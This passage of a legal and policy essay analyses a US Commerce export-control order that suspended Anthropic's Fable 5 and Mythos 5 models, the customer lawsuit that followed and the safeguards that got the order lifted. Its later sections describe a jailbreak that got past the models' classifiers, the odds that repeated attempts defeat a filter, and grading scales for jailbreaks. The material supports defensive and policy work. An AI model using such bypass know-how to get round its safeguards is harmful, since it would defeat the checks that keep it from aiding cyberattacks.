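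Critics already found this odd. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreign customer uses the program exactly as he would if it were installed on his own computer. Commerce could make the same argument about Fable 5, because where the model runs makes no difference to a hostile intelligence service looking for software flaws. This is a good reason to change the rule, but it does not show that the rule had already changed.

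The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also addressed access in the preamble to *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule it adopted after public comment. BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. It also wrote that the regulations do not control services as such, apart from narrow exceptions such as help with missiles or with chemical and biological weapons. It invited companies to contact BIS if any later government action contradicted that point.

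### The argument from distillation

The government would most likely answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way. If enough replies can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, Commerce could argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing it.

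The Harvard essay rejects the argument by comparing models to software. People write and read programs as source code, and computers run them as object code. Giving a foreign person in the United States the source code of a controlled program is a deemed export, but giving that person the object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source. If that possibility does not make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release.

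The object-code exclusion applies to deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country is still an export, so the exclusion helps a French engineer in Boston more than one in Lyon. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely mainly on the cloud opinions, which may not fully carry over to a model. Customers of the 2009 service ran programs on data they supplied themselves, while a user of Fable 5 may receive know-how he did not have. BIS's 2014 opinion allowed for that possibility, stating that there "may be export of technology" when someone uses a program in the cloud. The agency also warned in 2009 that different facts could produce different obligations.

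Concern about distillation would also justify a narrower control than the one Lutnick imposed. Distillation takes many queries, so officials could have limited how much each customer used the model, or required a licence for suspicious accounts. One question from Lyon reveals almost nothing about how to build Fable 5. The 2016 rule also suggests who should answer for this kind of theft. BIS reasoned that when a hacker breaks into a database and takes controlled technology, the hacker causes the release, not the unwitting victim. A laboratory that secretly distils a model looks more like the hacker than like Anthropic's customer. But the rule protects companies less if they know what is about to happen, and a developer that has received an official warning about a bypass might find it harder to claim ignorance.

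### How the lawyers divided

Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework "facially plausible" in contrast to the Pentagon's earlier supply-chain-risk label, which he thought legally dubious. But he also found it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which followed the letter's publication, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain" and described treating a chatbot's answer as a release as "a considerable stretch". Despite their differences, both thought that Commerce could probably control weights but doubted that it could control access.

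Loveless, an export lawyer, took the government's side more firmly in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She found the case for the order "persuasive" because export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. She thought officials who feared a dangerous leak could reasonably stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. Her argument for speed is serious, but her short article assumes that access was a deemed export, which is the disputed point, and does not discuss the cloud opinions.

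The Cato Institute (2026) pointed to earlier work by the Institute for Law and AI, which had raised the possibility that officials might one day use export controls to block people's access to certain AI models. Cato complained that this possibility had not been widely discussed, so developers had not planned for it. Since the June order, other developers that launch models with strong hacking abilities have to plan for a similar letter, even if they believe it would be unlawful.

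### Software the public already has

Anthropic had one more possible defence in section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts software and technology that are already public. The Harvard essay called this a "plausible out" because the exemption covers widely disseminated software. Under the definition BIS adopted in 2016, the test is whether an item has been available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

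Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of potential users, but none of them could copy the model or pass it on. On an ordinary reading, Anthropic had published a service and kept the software to itself, so the exemption would not apply. But the government would have difficulty arguing this while also claiming that every user received the model. If access is a release, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, three days before the letter. Commerce could still reply that the release was restricted, because users had to accept terms and had no right to redistribute anything. Mythos 5 would not qualify on any reading, because only selected organisations could use it.

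The exemption matters much more for open-weight models, whose developers post the weights online for anyone to download. During the 2016 rulemaking, one commenter called the treatment of internet posting a loophole, but BIS confirmed that published software and technology are not subject to the regulations, apart from certain encryption software. An "is informed" letter might stop a developer from posting weights, but it could do little about a model already on thousands of computers.

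Congress also barred Commerce from using section 4817 to control technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title. Section 1702(b) contains the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay describes the amendment as a limit on economic sanctions that the export regulations lack. That is true of the regulations generally, but the essay overlooks the cross-reference in section 4817, which Lutnick cited. A customer argues in a lawsuit that Fable 5 and its replies are informational materials. If a court agreed, Commerce could no longer base the order on section 4817 and would have to rely on section 744.22 alone.

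### What a second letter could do

If Commerce's June position is right, it could send a similar letter about almost any frontier model. Section 744.22 applies to any item the regulations cover and sets no minimum level of capability. Officials need only find an unacceptable risk, and the letter to Anthropic shows that they might not explain the finding. The Mayer Brown lawyers warn that the same reasoning could extend to other cloud products, particularly security tools that find software flaws. They also offer a narrower interpretation, in which BIS was concerned with these two models' offensive capabilities and claimed no power over AI models in general.

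Any American developer, or any cloud company that resells its models, could receive a letter. The letter would not affect a Chinese developer that runs its own model on its own servers in China, because that developer exports nothing from the United States.

Commerce could issue a second letter as quickly as the first, since officials could reuse much of the June wording and, in Kessler's view, skip interagency review. It can also lift a restriction piece by piece by letter, as it did on 26 June, when it in effect approved a list of Mythos 5 customers. If Anthropic had applied for licences for those customers, section 4817 would have required Commerce to follow the review procedure for licence applications.

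The next letter might not lead to a total shutdown. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June episode so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that knows which users are foreign could cut off only those users and keep its American customers. That would reduce the domestic damage from an order and might make officials more willing to send one.

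Whether the letter is lawful in each case would depend largely on whether access counts as an export.

| Who or what the letter covers | If access is an export | If access is not an export |
|---|---|---|
| A person abroad who uses the model online | BIS can require a licence | BIS can restrict only replies that contain controlled technology |
| A foreign person who uses it inside the United States | BIS can require a licence, as for a deemed export | The same limit applies |
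| Foreign employees who handle the weights | BIS can probably require a licence | BIS can probably still require one |
| A copy of the weights sent to a data centre abroad | BIS can require a licence | BIS can still require one |
| An American who uses the model at home | No licence, though the developer may cut him off if it cannot sort its users | No licence |
| Weights that the developer has already published | Probably outside the regulations | Outside the regulations |

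Commerce would keep considerable power even if a court ruled against it on access. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a licence for sending model weights abroad, as a developer does when it keeps copies in foreign data centres to serve customers there faster. Commerce can also act against Americans who knowingly help foreign military-intelligence services, without having to show an export, because ECRA directs the president to control such activities. BIS amended its rules in January 2021 to implement that part of the act. An order on that basis could require a developer to cut off accounts it knows belong to the GRU, but could not require it to cut off every foreign customer.

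Commerce could also write a rule. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest that BIS could put models above a stated technical threshold in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Unlike a private letter to one company, this would show every developer which abilities had concerned the government. Economic sanctions are a less promising substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard essay, but its sanctions powers are subject to the Berman Amendment, and it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Congress could settle the matter by giving BIS power over remote access, as a bill the House passed in January 2026 would do.

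Until a court or Congress settles the question, a developer that receives a letter has to treat the broad reading as if it were law. The licence requirement takes effect on delivery, even if BIS lacks the power it claims, and the company risks criminal penalties if it keeps the model running and turns out to be wrong about BIS's authority.

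## What remains in law when a company obeys and no court rules

Anthropic disputed the government's reasons for the June order but obeyed it and negotiated instead of challenging it in court. The one known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June 2026 and dropped the case after the models became available again. No judge decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed, so the order created no legal precedent. Government lawyers could still cite the order as an example of agency practice, or use Anthropic's compliance as evidence that a company can carry out such an order.

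### The customer's lawsuit

Legion, an American company based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for attorneys. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. Legion sued in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also planned to seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement while the case continued. Anthropic took no part in the suit. When reporters asked about the suit, Anthropic repeated that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

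Legion first had to explain why it was suing the government when Anthropic had switched off the models. A plaintiff in federal court must show that the defendant caused its injury. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reported Legion's allegation that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had about 90 minutes to comply or face penalties. Courts accept an injury that comes through another company if the government left that company little choice. The argument was strongest for the Canadian developers and weaker for Legion's American staff, because the order did not require Anthropic to cut off the Americans.

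On the merits, Legion alleged that the order exceeded three statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026): ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people normally challenge federal agencies, and the emergency-powers act behind most US economic sanctions. Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, that any frontier model could review code for flaws as Fable 5 did, and that Fable 5 was protected as informational material. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told reporters that he sued because the order set a dangerous precedent. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

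A full ruling could have settled whether a developer's customers may sue, and whether Commerce may control an emerging technology before completing the public process in the statute. It could also have settled whether the rule on foreign military intelligence covers ordinary users worldwide, and whether using a model remotely is an export. But a judge needs only one good reason to strike down an order and might have left most of these questions open. A decision on a preliminary injunction would have settled even less, because the judge would have decided only whether Legion was likely to win.

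Legion dropped the suit once its access returned. Its lawyers came from Spencer Fane, whose commentary on the episode also reported the 90-minute deadline. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of them, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A plaintiff who withdraws before the government has answered the complaint can usually sue again, so Legion can probably still challenge a future order.

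### How little review ECRA allows

Legion would have found the order hard to challenge in court even if it had stayed in force. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can set aside agency decisions that are unlawful, arbitrary or badly explained. But Congress exempted export controls from most of that act. Section 4821(a) of title 50, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), provides that functions under ECRA "shall not be subject to" the act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The only exceptions are for anti-boycott rules and for the hearing a company receives before Commerce imposes a civil penalty. A company that obeys never gets that hearing. An older edition of the U.S. Code contains nearly the same exemption for the previous export statute, so Congress has limited these lawsuits for decades.

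Two July 2022 decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington explain what remains. In the first, FedEx lost its challenge to the Commerce Department's practice of penalising carriers for helping with illegal exports even when they did not know about them. Millett (2022) wrote for the court in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* that a company may still ask a judge to stop an agency from acting ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. To win, the company must show that the agency plainly violated a clear and specific limit set by Congress; an ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. She repeated the court's earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a phrase the Supreme Court also used in a 2025 case about nuclear licensing.

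Eleven days later the court applied the same test to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on a list of restricted foreign parties over forced labour. The company argued that the statute's provision on the list mentioned threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, answered that another provision lets the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and that courts owe the executive branch extra deference on foreign affairs and national security. Government lawyers defending an order like the one to Anthropic could cite the same provision, and would need to show only that nothing in the statute clearly forbade the order.

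This test would have hurt some of Legion's arguments more than others. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably have failed at the start. Commentators were most interested in whether access is an export. That question depends heavily on Commerce's own regulations and opinions, and Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever be ultra vires. ECRA also defines "export", but if a judge found that definition ambiguous, Commerce would not have clearly violated it.

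Legion's argument about informational materials fitted the test better, because section 4817 expressly bars Commerce from using the section to control such materials. The argument also had some support from a 2020 ruling, in which a judge in the same courthouse blocked a Commerce ban on TikTok, partly because he thought the ban probably violated the protection for informational materials in the emergency-powers act. But TikTok carried videos made by its users, and a judge might treat the output of an AI model differently.

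The industry's long reliance on Commerce's cloud opinions would also have carried less legal weight than reliance does in other fields. An agency that reverses its position normally has to acknowledge the change and consider the people who relied on the old position. The Supreme Court derived this requirement from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Commerce could argue that ECRA frees it from that duty.

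Constitutional claims may offer a way around these limits. FedEx also argued that the penalties denied it due process. The trial court considered that claim but rejected it under a lenient test.

If Legion had lost under the ultra vires test, the ruling would have meant only that Commerce had made no extreme error. Officials and developers might still have treated it as approval of the order. Dropping the case at least spared other developers that risk.

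### Why the dispute ended with the order

The US Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes. Legion wanted the judge to set aside the order and stop its enforcement, but after 30 June, when the case was one week old, there was no order to set aside. A ruling would have given Legion's Canadian developers nothing they did not already have. A claim for money can continue after the conduct that caused the loss has ended, but the federal government is immune from most suits for damages, and Legion is not reported to have asked for any.

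Courts make two exceptions that might have kept it going.

The voluntary cessation doctrine prevents a defendant from stopping its conduct to get a lawsuit dismissed and then resuming it. The defendant ordinarily has to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. Some courts have applied this doctrine less strictly to the government. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (Pitman, 2023), the State Department had warned a company in 2013 that it might have exported controlled data without permission by posting files for 3D-printed guns online. The company took the files down and sued two years later. That suit ended in a settlement. During a second suit, the department gave up its authority over the files under a new rule, and Pitman dismissed the claims against the regulation as moot. He presumed that officials had acted in good faith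 and noted that they had begun the rule change before the second suit.

The Supreme Court was stricter a year later, in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Officials had taken Yonas Fikre, an American, off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on it based on what they then knew. The justices held unanimously that his case could continue, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list if he did the same things again.

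Legion could have made a good argument under *Fikre*. Lutnick lifted the order by letter, could have reimposed it the same way, and did not promise never to repeat it. Kessler's testimony in July also suggested that Commerce still claimed the power. Commerce could have replied that it lifted the order because Anthropic had fixed the problem, and that the talks had begun well before Legion sued. Commerce also had a better argument than the government had in *Fikre* because, with the new classifier in place, any later order would probably concern a different model or a different flaw. The government would have had to prove this, and its unwillingness to give up the claimed power would have made that harder.

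The other exception covers conduct that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The conduct must be too brief for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. Eighteen days is too short for a trial and an appeal, and the appeals court in Washington has treated orders lasting less than two years as ordinarily too short. But courts often ask whether an action is short by its nature, and Lutnick's letter had no expiry date. An "is informed" letter can last indefinitely, so Commerce could argue that the next challenger would have enough time to finish a case.

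Legion would also have needed to show that it was likely to be harmed again. The risk of an order against OpenAI would not have helped its case unless Legion used OpenAI's models, whatever Rothrock thought about the danger to other companies. The risk of an order against Anthropic's next model would have helped more, since Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models. Anthropic would have had a stronger case on this point, because it expected to release more capable models and had agreed to coordinate with the government on them.

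A dispute can disappear even after years in court. The State Department had a policy of denying every export licence that U.S. Ordnance, an American arms maker, applied for. The company sued in 2005, lost in the trial court and appealed. In April 2007, with the appeal pending, the department wrote that it would not bring an enforcement case and would again consider the company's applications one by one. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007). The company agreed that the letter had solved its immediate problem but still wanted to know whether courts could review denials of arms-export licences under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judges declined to answer. They rejected the voluntary-cessation argument because the company had given them no reason to expect a repeat and had shown no continuing harm.

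They also vacated, or erased, the trial court's decision, with the support of both sides. That made sense because the department had made U.S. Ordnance's appeal pointless, and without vacatur the company would have been stuck with a ruling against it that it could no longer challenge.

Commerce lifted the order before any judge could rule. If Legion had won in the trial court and Commerce had lifted the order during the appeal, the ruling might have survived. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a losing party who settles the case ordinarily cannot have the ruling erased. The same reasoning applies to an agency that loses and then withdraws its order.

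### When unchallenged practice gains legal weight

An agency can gain an advantage by acting the same way for a long time without being stopped. The fullest version of this idea, "historical gloss", concerns the president's constitutional powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in a concurrence that a "systematic, unbroken" practice can shape the meaning of "executive power" when presidents have long followed it with Congress's knowledge and nobody has questioned it.

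Frankfurter then tested the seizure of the mills against that standard. He compared it with a 1915 case in which the court upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from private claims. Presidents had made such withdrawals 252 times over 80 years. He found only three earlier seizures of private businesses in comparable circumstances, all within a six-month period in 1941, and decided they were too few and too isolated to meet the standard.

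The Supreme Court relied on a much longer practice in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the Iran hostage crisis, the president had suspended American companies' legal claims against Iran. No statute clearly authorised this, but presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had passed laws to help carry out the settlements. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that past practice does not create power by itself, but that a long practice Congress knows about and accepts can raise a presumption that Congress consented. He stressed that the decision was narrow.

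*Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (2012), by Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison, cautions against treating Congress's silence as consent. The usual argument assumes that Congress guards its powers jealously and so agrees when it does not object. Bradley and Morrison cite political science research showing that modern Congresses often do not guard their powers this way. Members may stay quiet because they support the president's party or cannot organise a majority. On this account, a court should want better evidence of acceptance than the absence of a new law.

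The June order falls well short of these standards. It was one confidential letter, in force for 18 days. Congress was not silent about it, since four House members sent Lutnick questions within a week. Until the order, Commerce's published position on remote access had supported the opposite view.

ECRA makes it hard for such letters to meet Frankfurter's test, because Congress can hardly accept a practice it does not know about. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(c), the president must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations. A private letter to one company does not amend them, so the committees may never hear of it.

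The government could still try to describe the practice more broadly, as telling companies by letter that they need a licence. That practice has a history, since Just Security reported that Commerce had used "is informed" letters fairly regularly in the chip trade. The narrower description is more convincing. It defines the practice as requiring a licence for every foreign user of an online service, which began in June 2026. Lawyers mainly questioned what Commerce could control with the letter, rather than whether the letter was a lawful form.

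Some practices in export law have much better claims to legal weight. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Congress accepted BIS's treatment of some releases inside the United States as exports by leaving it in place. The rule that FedEx challenged, on aiding illegal exports, was public and had an even longer history. Millett traced a version of it to 1954 and noted that Commerce removed the word "knowingly" in the 1980s. Congress renewed the rule in 2018, when it provided in ECRA that existing export regulations, orders and determinations would stay in effect until someone changed them.

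That provision may help Anthropic's side more than Commerce's. The cloud opinions and the 2016 explanation of "release" were already in place when Congress passed ECRA, so a developer could argue that Congress accepted the regulations as Commerce then understood them. But the provision also allows Commerce to modify what it preserved, and an advisory opinion may carry less weight than a regulation.

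Developers could also argue that the House's remote-access bill of January 2026 would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The appeals court in Washington would probably not be persuaded. Changji Esquel made nearly the same argument from a bill about human rights, and Katsas answered that a bill may simply settle a dispute about existing law. He also wrote that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command.

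Courts may also respect an agency's reading of a statute without treating it as historical gloss. When the Supreme Court ended its strongest form of deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it wrote that an interpretation deserves particular respect if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has kept it since. The interpretation in the June letter meets neither condition. More letters would gradually improve the government's position, especially if Commerce disclosed them to Congress and nobody sued. Frankfurter's treatment of the three seizures of 1941 suggests that two or three letters in quick succession would still not be enough.

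### When officials cite a company's past obedience

A government can also use a company's record of compliance against it. Apple faced this argument in 2015 and 2016, when prosecutors sought its help with locked iPhones under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple had unlocked phones under such orders before, at least 70 times by the government's count.

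In Brooklyn, prosecutors cited that record when they asked Magistrate Judge James Orenstein to make Apple unlock a drug defendant's phone. Apple objected this time, and in February 2016 Orenstein refused to issue the order despite the company's past cooperation. He rejected the government's view that the act allows any order Congress has not forbidden. He also found that the other factors a court must weigh, including the burden on Apple, did not support the request. Apple had not opposed the earlier orders, so the judges who issued them did not have to address its arguments.

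Prosecutors made a similar point in California, where the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. They told the court that Apple had consistently obeyed such orders for phones with older software. Apple answered that no court had authorised an order like this one, which would have required it to write new software to weaken its phones' security. The government got into both phones by other means and dropped its requests. No appeals court ruled, and Orenstein's decision binds no other judge.

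Past obedience was useful to prosecutors mainly as evidence that the work was possible and not too burdensome. Commerce could use the June episode the same way. Anthropic took both models offline within five hours and had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks, so a developer that claimed it could not do these things would have to explain why its case was different. A judge considering an injunction weighs the harm to each side, so evidence about the burden of complying would matter. The same record would also help the developer, since obeying the order cut off every American customer.

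A company that complies can also sign away legal rights. FedEx paid Commerce $370,000 and later $500,000 to settle two sets of charges, and both times it gave up the right to seek judicial review of the matter. About a year after the second settlement, it sued over the underlying rule, as Millett recounts. The waivers did not stop the court from hearing FedEx's challenge to how Commerce would apply the rule in future. There is no public account of Anthropic waiving any right to sue in exchange for the end of the June order. Even if it did, a waiver on FedEx's terms would not cover the next order.

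Yahoo's case shows what can happen when a company fights an order and loses. In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to help with warrantless surveillance of people believed to be outside the United States, under the temporary Protect America Act. Yahoo refused, arguing that the surveillance violated its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, ordered it to comply in April 2008. The government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began to comply in May while it appealed.

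The temporary law had expired in February 2008, but the orders to Yahoo remained in force, so the case did not become moot. In August the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review ruled against Yahoo. It accepted that the company could assert its customers' rights, but held that the government did not need a warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance and that the orders were reasonable. In January 2009 the court published a censored version of its ruling that did not name Yahoo, and the public learned the company's identity only in 2013.

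Other companies that received similar orders then faced a precedent from the appeals court above the surveillance court. If Yahoo had obeyed quietly, the government could have cited its cooperation, but the next company could still have asked the judges to consider the constitutional question afresh. A defeat for Anthropic in an ordinary export case would probably have settled less, because the court would have asked only whether Commerce had plainly broken the statute. The ruling would still have bound the trial judges in Washington, so the next developer to receive a letter would have had to persuade them that its case was different.

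## The fixes and promises that got the order lifted

Anthropic never risked a court defeat like Yahoo's, but to get its models back it had to add a safeguard to Fable 5 and make promises to the government. Miller quoted Lutnick's announcement that Commerce had withdrawn the controls after BIS evaluated "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models. The word "now" implies that the risks had fallen since 12 June. The new safeguard could explain a lower risk for Fable 5, but not for Mythos 5, which went to selected partners with fewer safeguards. For Mythos 5, Commerce presumably relied on the promises and the vetted list of users, or changed its mind.

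### The new classifier

Fable 5 launched with classifiers, and in July Anthropic explained what they should block. They should stop requests with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware. They should also stop work that both professionals and criminals do, such as developing exploits, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is asking. Anthropic rates finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, and ordinary debugging as benign.

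No classifier sorts requests perfectly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic did this before the launch on 9 June, so it was not a concession to the government.

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique got only as far as this margin, and that the work it unlocked was routine and defensive. That description fits the flaws Fable 5 found, since other models could find them too. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic's July list includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic responds that weaker models could write the same code.

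The company nevertheless worked with officials to train a classifier that recognises and blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of those weaker models, so someone repeating Amazon's experiment might still get the answer from it, unless its own safeguards stopped them. The classifier makes more sense as a way to keep people from using Fable 5 to take the technique further.

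Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in "over 99% of cases". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9 per cent, which does not appear in Anthropic's post. The difference matters when someone tries repeatedly. If one attempt in a hundred got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At one in a thousand, the chance would be just under 10 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse, which might catch someone who keeps trying. It adds that the few replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. But Anthropic did not explain what it counted as a case, how many cases it tried, or how well the classifier handles a reworded version of the technique.

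Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often. CyberScoop reported that some security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards blocked routine defensive work. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can judge whether blocking the technique, which Anthropic said gave attackers nothing new, justifies the additional false alarms.

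### What outsiders have checked

CAISI's favourable verdict covered the safeguards both before and after the change, so it does not show how much the new classifier added. The public knows the verdict only from Anthropic's summary.

The public has better independent evidence about Fable 5's general resistance to attack. In late July, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a field, with 1,500 attacks. The same method produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against two rival models. This result does not test Anthropic's claim about Amazon's technique, which is narrower.

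Anthropic also invited researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found this programme more open than most. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the programme excludes jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers would also need Amazon's report to verify the block rate.

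### What Anthropic promised, and who can enforce it

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three promises. Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Ghaffary and Eastland quote the letter with "deter" instead of "detect". Either way, the promise does not specify how much Anthropic must do.

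Anthropic offered more in its own post the same day. It made four commitments:

- **Early access.** The government will get expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also join the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the June executive order.
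- **Research.** Dedicated Anthropic teams will work on "shared government priorities", and the company will provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

The company described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The early access extended testing that had begun before the order. The post did not specify how early the access would be, how large the teams would be or how much computing power they would get.

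Anthropic had reasons to make concessions. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that open hostility with the administration or the threat of another shutdown could hinder the listing. Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, and hoped that its arrangements with the government might offer "the beginnings of a template" for global coordination.

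Commerce can enforce the promises in the letter by requiring a licence again. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". No reported passage sets a fine for breaking a promise. Anthropic would face the export-control penalties only if Commerce reimposed the requirement and the company then exported without a licence.

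Commerce also does not have to wait for a broken promise. A new jailbreak, or a new official's view of an old one, could count as a change in circumstances. The promises therefore add little to whatever legal power Commerce had in June. They could matter more politically, because a broken promise would give officials a better public argument for a second letter than Commerce gave for the first.

The commitments in Anthropic's post look harder to enforce, because the post sets no deadlines or penalties. Officials might argue that "its commitments" in Lutnick's letter include them, since Anthropic called them commitments the same day. A late threat report could then become grounds for a new licence requirement. Anthropic could answer that Lutnick listed what the company had agreed to and that the rest was voluntary. In the passages reporters quoted, Commerce promised nothing in return about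 advance notice, evidence or the length of any future order, so customers who depend on Fable 5 have no government commitment to invoke.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic argued that officials had overreacted to a minor bypass, but there was no agreed standard for rating how serious a bypass was. On 30 June it announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It had published an early version by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

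The draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five grades, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Graders add up scores for four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
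- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

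If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right, Amazon's bypass would also get CJS-0. One would expect that result from a scale that Anthropic drafted three weeks after the order. The result does not answer the concern that Zvi expressed with his bear, because the scale measures only what a jailbreak has been shown to unlock. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise a provisional grade if they think the score understates the danger, but never lower it. It is unclear whether they could raise the grade of a jailbreak that scored zero for capability gain, since grading is supposed to stop there.

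The proposal gave much less detail about what should follow from a grade. In its June post, Anthropic described a response only to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. It would begin adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity, and a new team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The post did not say what grade would justify withdrawing a model or when a government should step in.

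In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a similar scale. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, called the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's. The Forum scores four closely related factors from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. The Forum advises developers to handle jailbreaks that score zero through their usual policies and security ratings instead of ignoring them.

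Kumari pointed out in *Explained* that the Forum's scale could help developers decide what to fix first. But the Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime, so by early December the industry had only a published draft. Federal agencies had also issued guidance, but it did not grade jailbreaks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing.

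### Whether the remedy makes the next demand cheaper

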